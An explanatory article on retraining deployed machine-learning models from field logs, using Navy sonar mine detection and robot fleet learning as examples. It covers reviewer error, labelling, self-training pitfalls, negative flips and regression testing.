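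The main demonstration took place at a naval exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, from the Navy office that runs the programme, said the participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated detectors to operators. DIU announced the results in June 2024 and moved the five companies towards production contracts.

Updates became much faster in all the accounts, but the figures differ. Domino's later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, and its blog post *Mean time to effect* (2026) give shorter times than the company's 2024 release.

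| Who made the statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DIU project leader, in Bloomberg | Six months to deploy a model | Less than a week |
| Heads of DIU and the Pentagon's AI office, in Beck and Plumb | Six months to update a model | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, 2024 (vendor) | Six months to deploy, 12 months to retrain | Two weeks for each |
| Domino Data Lab, 2026 (vendor) | Six months to deploy, 12 months to retrain | Six days for each |

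ExecutiveBiz and Fiddler report a 97% reduction for the exercise, which would shorten six months to five or six days. Shortening it to two weeks would be a 92% reduction. None of these accounts gives the starting point of the measured period. If it starts once the images have labels, the figure leaves out the time people spend finding and judging the failures. Domino's quotations also need care, because the case study attributes to Ford a sentence that the 2024 release attributed to Beck.

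DIU officials told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and used 10 fewer sailors.

In April 2025, Axios's *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported a further award to Domino that would expand the project beyond mines. News reports describe the contract that followed a year later as worth up to $99.7 million. The official notice, in the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026*, gives a firm price of $16,596,632 for 12 months. The total reaches an estimated $99,745,337 only if the Navy takes up four one-year options, which would run to April 2031. The notice describes the purchase as "machine learning" and mentions neither AMMO nor mines.

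A Reuters report in Military Times connected the contract to AMMO and to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. This was a vendor's hypothetical example, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The Navy would also need recordings or good simulations of the Iranian mines, which faster software doesn't provide.

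### What the Navy has disclosed about AMMO

The public statements about AMMO give figures for speed, but they don't include a detection rate, the number of false alarms per square kilometre, or a comparison of an old detector with a new one on the same seabed. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, said in Domino's case study that his people could update models while "remaining confident in their performance", but he gave no figures. There may be good reasons for leaving these out, since an enemy who knew where the detectors fail could lay mines there.

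Fiddler says its product passed all three phases of government acceptance testing, which covered functionality, security and automated deployment. These tests of the monitoring software don't establish that any particular detector finds mines. Chen's slides include "model performance validation" in the AMMO workflow but give no pass mark. Beck and Plumb say the Pentagon expects vendors to supply evaluation datasets with their models for regression tests, which check whether a new version fails on cases the old one handled. They don't report how AMMO applied this general policy.

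Bloomberg reported that sailors receive images and check them, and that the models had mostly replaced the chore of going through the footage. It isn't public who decides that a detector needs retraining, whether a second person checks the images, or whether the sailors see whole scans or only the detector's finds. If they see only the finds, they can't catch a mine that the detector missed.

In January 2023, the Navy asked small companies for target recognition algorithms that could learn from operators' decisions without losing earlier performance. According to its request, Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, performance fell in coastal waters with mixed seabeds and abundant marine life. The Navy proposed to check the new algorithms against the known positions of targets. When a bidder asked about future changes of sensor, the Navy replied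 that it did not expect an algorithm to work on datasets it had not been trained on.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described trials of Knifefish, a separate Navy mine-hunting vehicle, in which operators completed six missions in each of two areas. Inside Defense quoted the office's criticism that these areas resembled the ones where developers had trained and tuned the classifier. Defense Daily reported that the office therefore could not assess how Knifefish would perform in new environments. The test targets also included a limited number of mine types that developers had also used. A team that retrained its detector in six days and tested it in the same bay would be open to the same criticism.

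### How reliable the reviewers are

Triage, labelling and counting false alarms all depend on people recognising what they see. No public experiment seems to have measured how often mine-hunting analysts or driving-log reviewers miss things because those things are rare. The closest evidence comes from simulated baggage screening and from medicine.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

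Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they let participants correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Slips seem to explain part of the effect in simple displays but less of it in cluttered displays, which are more like sonar images.

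The effect also appears in experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

If the sonar team's detector finds 90% of mines and a reviewer dismisses 30% of those as rocks, the two together find only 63%. The dismissed mines go into the log as false alarms, so the team may conclude that the detector reports too much and raise its threshold when they should lower it.

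Automated suggestions cause a different kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. New annotators who review a detector's proposed labels may be similarly prone to accepting wrong ones.

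Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore and colleagues, 2015) found that 115 pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis in 75% of readings overall, but in only 48% of readings for atypia, a category between harmless tissue and cancer.

High overall agreement can hide disagreement about which clips show model errors. Suppose two triage analysts sort 200 clips. They agree that 10 are model errors and 170 are something else, but each calls a different 10 of the remaining 20 model errors. They agree on 90% of all the clips, but on only 10 of the 30 that either of them called a model error, and a decision to retrain would rest on those 30. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

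### Reducing reviewers' errors

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of mines independently, together they miss only 9%. But if half of each person's misses are mines so overgrown that everyone takes them for rocks, together they miss about 18%. The method more than doubles the labour, because the second reviewer has to work without seeing the first one's answer and a third person has to settle disagreements.

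A team can check how well its reviewers are doing by adding known cases to their queue, such as old sonar images of confirmed mines, and counting how many they find. A precise estimate needs many planted cases. If analysts miss 15 out of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Analysts mustn't be able to recognise the planted mines by the age or quality of the images, and the team has to remove them before anybody acts on the results.

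Planting a few cases may not make people more alert. Evans and colleagues added cancer cases slowly enough to keep cancer rare, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people become more reluctant to answer "yes" when targets are rare, although their ability to tell targets from other objects stays much the same. Several attempts to change this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and people stayed less reluctant when targets became rare again. For the sonar team, this might mean ten minutes of practice images before each shift.

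Hiding the model's answer can reduce people's reliance on its suggestions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they tended to like the designs less.

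Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a commercial survey company, offers something close to this at sea. According to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), its vehicles send each detected object ashore with a sonar image, usually within five minutes of finishing a survey line. Analysts can view the detection with and without the model's interpretation, then accept, reject or annotate it, and the company uses their decisions in retraining. But an analyst who opens an image from a list of detections already knows that the model found something there. To hide the model's output fully, the company would have to mix in images where the model found nothing.

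## How reviewed logs become a new model

When reviewers attribute a failure to the model, engineers need labelled examples to retrain it. A robot arm's log may also contain the movements of a person who took over the controls, and the model can learn to copy them.

### Three ways to make labels

To label images by hand, an annotator opens each one, draws a box around each object and picks a name from a list. Written instructions have to specify details such as whether a box includes the acoustic shadow behind a mine, or the model will train on two different definitions. The list should also include "unsure", because if annotators have to guess, their guesses look the same in the training file as the labels they were certain of.

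A larger model can do the first labelling instead. Abbaspour and colleagues describe models that run on computers outside the car and label objects, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space. These models don't have to fit on the car's computer or run in real time, and they can use the whole recording, including later images that show what the car missed earlier.

Most of the saving comes from having people correct machine labels. In *DriveFoundry*, a vision-language model drafts the annotations, and experts correct and verify them. Xiaomi EV also uses the corrections to retrain the drafting model. This method is weaker at catching objects the model missed. Annotators will probably notice a box wrongly drawn around a stone, but they can more easily overlook a mine without a box because nothing on the screen marks it.

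Scattered label errors do limited harm to training, because correct labels for similar images outweigh them. Consistent errors teach the model a wrong rule and also distort the test scores. Suppose 10 of the 200 "mines" in the sonar team's test set are really rocks, and the score is the share of those 200 that a detector flags. A detector that finds every real mine and ignores every rock scores 95%, while one that also repeats the annotator's mistakes scores 100%.

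The team can estimate its labeling error rate by asking two experts to relabel 200 random images without seeing the existing labels. If the experts agree that 8 of the existing labels are wrong, the estimated rate is 4%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. The team should also check which images the errors are in, because eight errors on weed-covered mines matter much more than eight spread over every kind of object.

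### Training on a model's own labels

If the team uses version 1 instead of annotators to label the new recordings for version 2, version 1's mistakes end up in the training data. Suppose the vehicle has passed over 100 mines, 60 lying in the open and 40 under weed. Version 1 finds 57 of the open ones and 10 of the weed-covered ones. The team labels whatever version 1 reported as "mine" and everything else as "seabed", including the 33 mines it missed, 30 of which were under weed.

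| | Labelled "mine" | Labelled "seabed" | Score from version 2 | Reported by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 open mines | 57 | 3 | 0.95 | 60 |
| 40 weed-covered mines | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0 |

Training pushes the score for images that look alike towards the share of them labelled "mine". If version 2 can't tell one weed-covered mine from another, it gives all 40 a score of about 0.25 and, with a reporting threshold of 0.5, reports none of them. Retraining has removed version 1's few errors on open mines, but also its few detections under weed. The true detection rate has fallen from 67% to 60%.

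A test that uses version 1's labels would hide most of this. Version 1 would score 100%, while version 2 would score 85% because it finds 57 of the 67 labelled mines. The three open mines version 2 newly finds would count as false alarms.

A few corrections can reverse the result. If an annotator finds and corrects 11 of the 30 mislabelled mines, 21 of the 40 weed-covered mines will have the right label. Their score then rises above 0.5, and version 2 reports all of them. The change would be less abrupt in practice, because real images vary more than in this example and the bay also contains weed-covered rocks. A larger offline model could also supply the missing labels, unless it learned from the same flawed examples as version 1.

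### Tampered and mismatched records

Someone who can alter a team's logs can also alter what its next model learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. An intruder might change labels, add false recordings or delete real ones, and the training software would process the result as ordinary data. Forty weed-covered mines would be a tiny part of a training set of 100,000 images. Changing the labels on most of them would hardly affect overall accuracy, but it would determine whether version 2 reports such mines. An adversary may not need access to the files, since a fleet that retrains on whatever it encounters will also record objects that someone has placed to mislead it.

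To defend the training data, engineers first record each item's origin: the machine and sensor, the time, the software version, and the person or program that labelled it. The vehicle can add a digital signature to each file so that engineers can detect later changes. If they find that an intruder used an annotator's account, they can remove everything from that account and retrain the model. A signature doesn't prove that the scene was genuine or that an honest annotator labelled it correctly.

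Recording where data came from also helps keep accidental errors out of the logs. In the 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot's control process could crash while a computer in the cloud was still working out its next movement. If the replacement process accepted the late reply, the log would pair that movement with the wrong camera image, and the model would train on the mismatch without any error message appearing. The researchers therefore tagged every observation and reply with the process's identity, and each new process discarded replies meant for its predecessor. During the main run, a fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average.

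In *DriveFoundry*, identifiers link each driving scene to the possible manoeuvres and the judgements about them, so engineers can trace a failure back to the annotation behind it. Once an expert revises that annotation, the training software stops using the old version.

### Fine-tuning, forgetting and replay

Engineers can use the new labels to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune the existing one. Training from scratch discards version 1's parameters and uses all the data, old and new. It takes more computing, and because training involves random choices, it can change how the model handles cases unrelated to the new data. Fine-tuning adjusts version 1's parameters. It takes less computing, but it can overwrite values that the model relied on for old cases, causing forgetting.

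Engineers control the balance through the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = (1 − w) L_old(θ) + w L_new(θ)

L_old is the average error on the old data, L_new is the average error on the new data, and w is the weight on the new data, between 0 and 1. With w = 1, the model trains only on new data. A smaller w requires mixing in old examples, which is called replay.

A detector with two parameters is enough to show the effect. It gives each patch of seabed the score

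score = θ₁ × echo + θ₂ × ripples

where "echo" is 1 if the patch contains a bright echo, and "ripples" is 1 if the seabed is rippled. The detector reports a mine if the score is above 0.6. Version 1 has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, which works on flat sand, where bright echoes come from mines. In the new bay, the crests of the ripples also return bright echoes, and version 1 reports every one.

The team collects images of ripple crests, for which the right score is 0. If the error is the squared difference from the right score, it is L_new = (θ₁ + θ₂)² on these images and L_old = (θ₁ − 1)² on the old data. Both parameters contribute equally to a ripple crest's score, so fine-tuning on ripples alone lowers both by the same amount until they add up to zero.

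| Detector | θ₁ | θ₂ | Mine on sand | Ripple crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on ripples only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on ripples and replayed sand | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Without replay, the false alarms stop, but the detector also stops reporting mines on sand, although the team gave it no new images of sand. With replay, training finds values that work for both seabeds. In this case, any w between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the same result. When a model can't fit both seabeds, w determines which one it fits worse. This detector would still miss mines among ripples. A real one would have to tell mines from ripple crests by shape or shadow.

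For this reason, *DriveFoundry* trains on the corrected cases and a sample of earlier data. Replaying earlier data protects only the abilities that the stored data still covers. If the sonar team deletes its images of flat mud to save space, a later version of the model may lose its ability to find mines there, and the team can't test for that loss without those images.

### Learning from a person's corrections

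A robot arm has to choose movements as well as recognise objects, and engineers call the model that chooses the movements a policy. The simplest way to train a policy is by imitation, which makes it more likely to choose the movements a person made in each situation. Skilled demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a small slip can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers. Corrections help because they start from positions where the robot has already gone wrong.

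Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tested a system called Sirius, in which a person watches the robot the whole time and takes over when it performs badly or is about to. Training then maximises the average over the recorded data of

w(s, a) log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a the movement, π(a | s) the probability that the policy gives that movement, and w its weight. Human corrections get a high weight, and the robot's movements just before a takeover get a low one. Suppose a robot brings a peg to a hole at the wrong angle, and the operator takes over, straightens the peg and inserts it. The next policy trains heavily on the straightening and very little on the crooked approach.

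This assumes that people take over promptly. If the operator reacts five seconds late and the software lowers the weight of only the last second before the takeover, four seconds of bad movement stay in the training data at the normal weight.

Under Sirius, the robot works with one policy while computers train the next. Its success rate was 8% higher than that of the best earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real-world tasks. The researchers could also keep just a carefully chosen 15% of the recordings without losing performance.

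Its successor, Sirius-Fleet, adds software that predicts anomalies while the robots work. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes tests on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy and the anomaly predictors on the new recordings and interventions. They scored the robot's success on its own separately from its success with human help. The combined score can stay high even with a poor policy if people intervene often enough.

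Many teams also track how often people intervene. *ARMADA* (2025) tested another system for several robots. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but the ARMADA robots had needed more help in the first round and so had more room to improve. The rate also depends on the operators, who intervene less when they are tired or have come to trust the robot, even if the policy is no better.

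The corrections can be wrong too. A remote assistant has given a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus, and a model that learned from that answer would repeat the mistake. Even sound corrections can lack variety. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies for the three harder tasks sometimes did worse when trained on corrections from a single robot than when trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that the policies had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

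### Learning from results

A policy trained only by imitation can't be expected to outperform the people it copies. It also learns nothing from failed attempts. Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded attempts of all kinds and favours the actions that led to better results.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method of this type called RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It has three steps, which engineers can repeat:

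1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and can take over to correct mistakes.
2. Engineers train a value function, a model that estimates from the camera images how much longer the task will take and recognises when it is failing.
3. They use these estimates to judge every recorded action, then retrain the policy.

The judgement on an action is its advantage, the difference between how things turned out and what the value function expected:

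A(t) = r(t) + … + r(t + n − 1) + V(t + n) − V(t)

Here r is the reward at each step, V is the value, and n is the number of steps considered. Suppose the reward is −1 for every second, and a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 40 seconds left, so V = −40. If the estimate falls to 30 seconds after two seconds, the advantage is −2 − 30 + 40 = 8. If the robot instead lets go of a sleeve in those two seconds and the estimate rises to 50 seconds, the advantage is −2 − 50 + 40 = −12.

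The policy trains on all the actions, with an extra input that marks each one as better or worse. Engineers set this input to "better" when they deploy the robot. People give one label per attempt, and the value function uses those labels to rate every action. If it rates a kind of action wrongly, the policy trains on the wrong ratings, much as version 2 of the sonar detector trained on version 1's mistakes.

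Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of completions in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These long runs show endurance, but they don't show that every attempt succeeded.

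### Sixteen robots learning eight tasks

RECAP collects a batch of attempts before each round of retraining. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots kept working while a central computer updated their shared policy and sent them a new version every 50 training steps. People labelled the results and took over when an attempt needed correcting. The online training ran for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

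The robots restocked groceries in four settings and did four longer jobs: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The researchers compared their method with three other ways to train a policy, including their own version of RECAP.

| Training method | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
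| Imitation with online corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, recorded data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, with online training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The average of 0.95 combines two kinds of score. Restocking attempts were scored as either successes or failures. For the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step a full point, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, or nothing, so 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots completed 91% of the jobs. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, a robot would complete all six steps of a job only 53% of the time.

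Online training lowered none of the eight scores, so there was no sign of forgetting on these tasks. The researchers replayed old data along with the new, and during online training they didn't update the part of the policy that interprets images and language. They didn't report on abilities outside the eight tasks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

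### What 96 robots added

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people no longer took over during the final stage of training. The policy learned only from the robots' own successes, and failures determined which successes it practised most:

1. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end.
2. It searches the successful attempts, from any robot, for stretches that look similar and have the arms in similar positions.
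3. It makes the policy train more often on those stretches, along with the seconds just before and after them.

For example, if a robot drops a charger while packing a phone box, the policy trains more on recordings of other robots holding the charger properly at that point. It never trains on the failed movements. Each success rate below comes from 120 trials on the robots kept out of training.

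| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain on flowers is one more successful attempt out of 120, but the other gains are substantial. The final policies' success rate was also an average of 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people who operated the robots remotely.

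An earlier stage, in which operators took over to make corrections, had already raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. Learning without takeovers then raised it to 97.3%. So the results support dropping human corrections once a policy is fairly good, but they don't show that a fleet could start without them.

The same loop can also make a policy worse. With only eight robots, the success rates on stool assembly and phone packing fell below their starting levels. In further tests on phone packing, the researchers used 16 robots and changed one setting at a time. The full method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. Training equally on all successes lowered it to 64.2%, and leaving out the extra seconds around each matched stretch lowered it to 57.5%.

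Sending out new versions more often didn't help either. The 86.7% came from updates every 500 training steps, while updates every 100 steps gave 75.0%. The researchers suggest that a very short interval leaves too little time to collect experience with each version. The 75.0% is close enough to 79.2% that the policy may not really have got worse.

### Retraining within an hour

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy and returned it to the robot within one working session. Their system, TIDE, learned four tasks on one two-armed robot: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each task took less than an hour from the first attempt to the final version of the policy. The operator took over when necessary and confirmed each success, and the software discarded failed attempts. After five successes, the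 software produced a new version, which the robot began using at the start of a later attempt.

TIDE trains the policy without a value function. During training, the policy receives an extra input from the log that shows whether the human or the policy controlled each stretch of movement. When the robot works alone, the researchers set that input to "human". In the bit-insertion session, people controlled the robot for only 3.7% of the recorded time, so the software balanced the human and policy data to keep the policy data from outweighing the corrections.

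On bit insertion, the policy made 80.0% of the possible progress through the task. It made 65.0% when trained without the source labels, and 67.5% when trained with only the human-controlled parts of the new recordings. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the differences are uncertain.

The software took five new examples for every old one, so w = 5/6 in the formula above. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the policy kept its older abilities over the long term. They also note that keeping only successes may bias the data. For example, the policy never trains on a badly tangled chain if nobody can untangle it.

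### Speed and the time to check

The systems differ in what they still ask of people, and in how soon a new version goes to work.

| System | What people do during training | When a new version goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius | Watch constantly, take over | After each round |
| Sirius-Fleet | Take over | After each round |
| RECAP | Label results, take over if they choose | After each batch of attempts |
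| *Learning while Deploying* | Label results, take over | Every 50 training steps |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Label results, reset the scene, watch for danger | Every 500 training steps in the best setting |
| TIDE | Take over, confirm successes, reset the scene | After five successes |

None of the training procedures described here requires a new version to pass an acceptance test before it controls a robot. Sirius, Sirius-Fleet and RECAP work in rounds, so a team could add a test between rounds. In the three faster systems, a team would have to interrupt the learning to run a test.

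Fast updates can reduce the number of corrections an operator has to make, because the model is retrained after the first few. With a frozen model, the operator has to keep correcting the same mistake. Fast updates also mean that new data comes from the newest version, so people correct the mistakes it still makes.

Gu and colleagues tested how much updating during the session matters by comparing TIDE with a policy that stayed frozen while collecting data for the same length of time, then received the same amount of training at the end. TIDE completed as many bit insertions in 20 attempts as the comparison policy, and had one more success on each towel task and two more on chain packing. These differences are too small to show that updating during the session produced a better final policy. The clear benefit was that improved versions could be used before the session ended.

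The objection to a fast loop is that it removes the pause between versions. Without that pause, the policy may learn to compensate for a fault such as a loose camera before an analyst discovers that it caused the failures. A wrong label or a tampered recording would also affect the policy on the robots before anyone had reviewed it. The poor results with eight and sixteen robots, which only the final trials revealed, show that a loop can appear to work normally, with robots running and data arriving, while it produces a worse policy.

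Testing every version would make retraining much slower. TIDE's bit-insertion session produced about eight versions from 41 successful attempts, which averaged 32 seconds each. Testing each version 20 times would take 84 minutes of robot time in total, about four times as long as the recordings used for training.

A team can instead let the policy change during a supervised session, then freeze the last version and test only that version before the robot works unsupervised. The operator must be able to stop the robot safely while it runs untested versions, so this won't work for a car in traffic. For bit insertion, 20 attempts with the final version would take about ten minutes plus resets, but such a short test would detect only a large decline in performance.

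## How the retrained model is tested against the old one

Suppose the sonar team knows the true identity of 10,000 contacts, which are things that stand out in a sonar image. The detector has to classify each one as a mine or as something harmless. Version 1 classifies 9,500 correctly and version 2 gets 9,600, so accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%. Comparing the two versions contact by contact is less reassuring.

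| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Version 1 wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Version 2 corrects 300 of the old errors and makes 200 new ones. Each new error is a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Researchers who study classifiers call it a negative flip, and the negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all cases that flip this way:

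NFR = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

An update that fixed 100 contacts and broke none would also score 96%, with an NFR of zero.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether the overall gain could be luck. It ignores the 9,500 contacts on which the versions agree and compares the number of fixes, b, with the number of new errors, c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (300 − 200)² / 500 = 20

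If fixes and new errors were equally likely, a value this large would turn up less than once in 100,000 comparisons. With a tenth of the data, 30 fixes and 20 new errors, the value would be 2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The calculation assumes that the contacts are independent. If the vehicle passed each object ten times, the 500 changed contacts may come from only 50 objects, and the evidence is then closer in strength to 30 fixes against 20 new errors.

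### Where the new errors fall

McNemar's test also treats every error alike. All 200 new errors could belong to one rare and dangerous class:

| Class | Contacts | Version 1 right | Version 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and other harmless objects | 9,000 | 8,560 | 8,860 |
| Mines in the open | 750 | 720 | 720 |
| Half-buried mines | 250 | 220 | 20 |

This might happen if the team retrained on many images of rocks with faint shadows, and version 2 classifies anything with a faint shadow as a rock. It raises 300 fewer false alarms than version 1, but its detection rate for half-buried mines has dropped from 88% to 8%. If the team counts a missed mine as 100 false alarms, version 1's errors total 6,440 points and version 2's total 26,140. Tests at large companies can also miss regressions, as happened at Waymo in August 2025.

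Robot policies can have the same problem. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the scene while a simulated robot is working, ran fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs of attempts, with and without the change. It compares conditions rather than model versions, but the arithmetic is the same. SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop in success, 11 percentage points, but lost 56.1% of the attempts that had succeeded without the change, the largest share of any policy. Its overall drop was small because it succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed attempts. MolmoAct2 lost the smallest share, 20.8%.

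### Why retraining breaks cases that used to work

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "negative flip" and measured how often it happens in image classification. It compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each copy is right on half of those, replacing one with the other means getting 5.2% of the images wrong that the old copy got right, with no improvement in overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet with a much stronger modern network still caused negative flips on 3% of the images.

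Training minimizes average error, and many different sets of parameters have about the same average error while failing on different images. Adding data doesn't prevent this. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but the new model misclassified 3.98% of the test images that the old one had classified correctly, measured as a share of the whole test set. Fine-tuning from the old parameters didn't eliminate these new errors either. Forgetting can cause regressions when a model learns something new, but *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes regressions from forgetting because an update can also break cases within the same task.

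Since accurate models have fewer errors to disagree about, Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate. It divides the NFR by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently:

relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − E_old) × E_new)

E_old and E_new are the error rates of the old and new models. The sonar team gets 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.04), or 53%. When Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice, the figure was about 30%. The tasks are very different, but 53% would be a reason to look for a specific problem.

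Their remedy, focal distillation, penalizes the new model during training when its output moves away from the old model's. The penalty is six times as heavy on images the old model classified correctly. This cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to the images the old model got right helped little on one dataset and made the flips more common on another. Averaging sixteen networks brought the NFR down to 1.7%, but a small vehicle may not have the computing power to run that many.

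Later papers describe other ways an update can make a model worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines updates that add categories. The new categories leave less room between neighbouring categories, so a slight shift can change answers that used to be confident. The sonar team would face this risk if it split "harmless" into "rock" and "wreckage". An updated model can also become easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs, and according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), focal distillation was not designed for that problem.

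Engineers would save work if they could predict which cases will break. Yan and colleagues found that the flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but many other images were just as uncertain. *RiskBlend* (2026) combines several risk signals to decide which test cases to run first, which is useful when testing is slow. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for which samples a language model will do worse on after an update. A team that has the time and computing power to run every case through both versions should therefore do so.

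### Held-out data

The 10,000 contacts are held-out data, meaning labelled recordings that neither version has trained on. Engineers usually keep two such sets, one for choosing between candidates and another for the final test. Abbaspour and colleagues say the final test set should cover the different parts of the operating domain, since a large test set from flat sand gives little evidence of how a model performs on ripples.

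This is the least expensive way to test a detector, and both versions can run on exactly the same images. However, *LFA* (2026) points out that mean average precision, a common summary score, can hide individual missed objects because it averages within and across classes. *LFA* instead matches each real object with a detected box of the same class if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. A real object without a match counts as a miss. With this method, the sonar team can list every mine that version 1 found and version 2 missed.

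The main danger is leakage, which occurs when test cases are too similar to the training data to test anything new. Suppose the vehicle passed over each object in the new bay several times, and the team split the images randomly between retraining and testing. Many test images would then show the same rocks and mines as the training images, from slightly different positions.

Leakage of this kind favours the new version in particular, because version 1 never trained on that bay. Suppose version 1 finds 80% of the test mines. Version 2 finds 95% of those it trained on and 75% of those it didn't. If four-fifths of the test mines also appear in its training data, its score is

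0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

The team would see an improvement from 80% to 91% even though version 2 is worse on new mines. To avoid this misleading result, the team should keep all images of the same object on the same side of the train-test split, and preferably test on images from a different bay. Comparing embeddings can help find near-duplicates the team missed.

Held-out data also can't show what a machine's actions lead to. According to Xu and colleagues, a driving model's scores on recorded data may not reflect how well it drives on the road, so researchers increasingly test models by having them control a simulated car.

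### A library of past failures

Most teams keep a collection of cases that went wrong before and rerun them whenever the model changes. Ullrich and colleagues describe how Tesla adds to its unit tests as new errors turn up in its fleet, so that later networks don't repeat them. Rerunning old cases quickly shows when a known fault has returned, and the collection preserves a record of past failures when staff leave.

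A regression is a case that version 1 got right and version 2 gets wrong, so a library made up only of version 1's failures can't contain one. Version 1 scores zero on such a library, and any candidate that fixes something looks better. The library therefore also needs cases that have always worked and failures that earlier updates fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this mixture for language-model software. Its frozen test suite combines past failures with cases from the system's core work, and runs automatically after every change. The new version's output can differ from the old one's as long as it still meets the requirements. This suits robots too, since a new policy may reach for a cup from the other side and still do the job.

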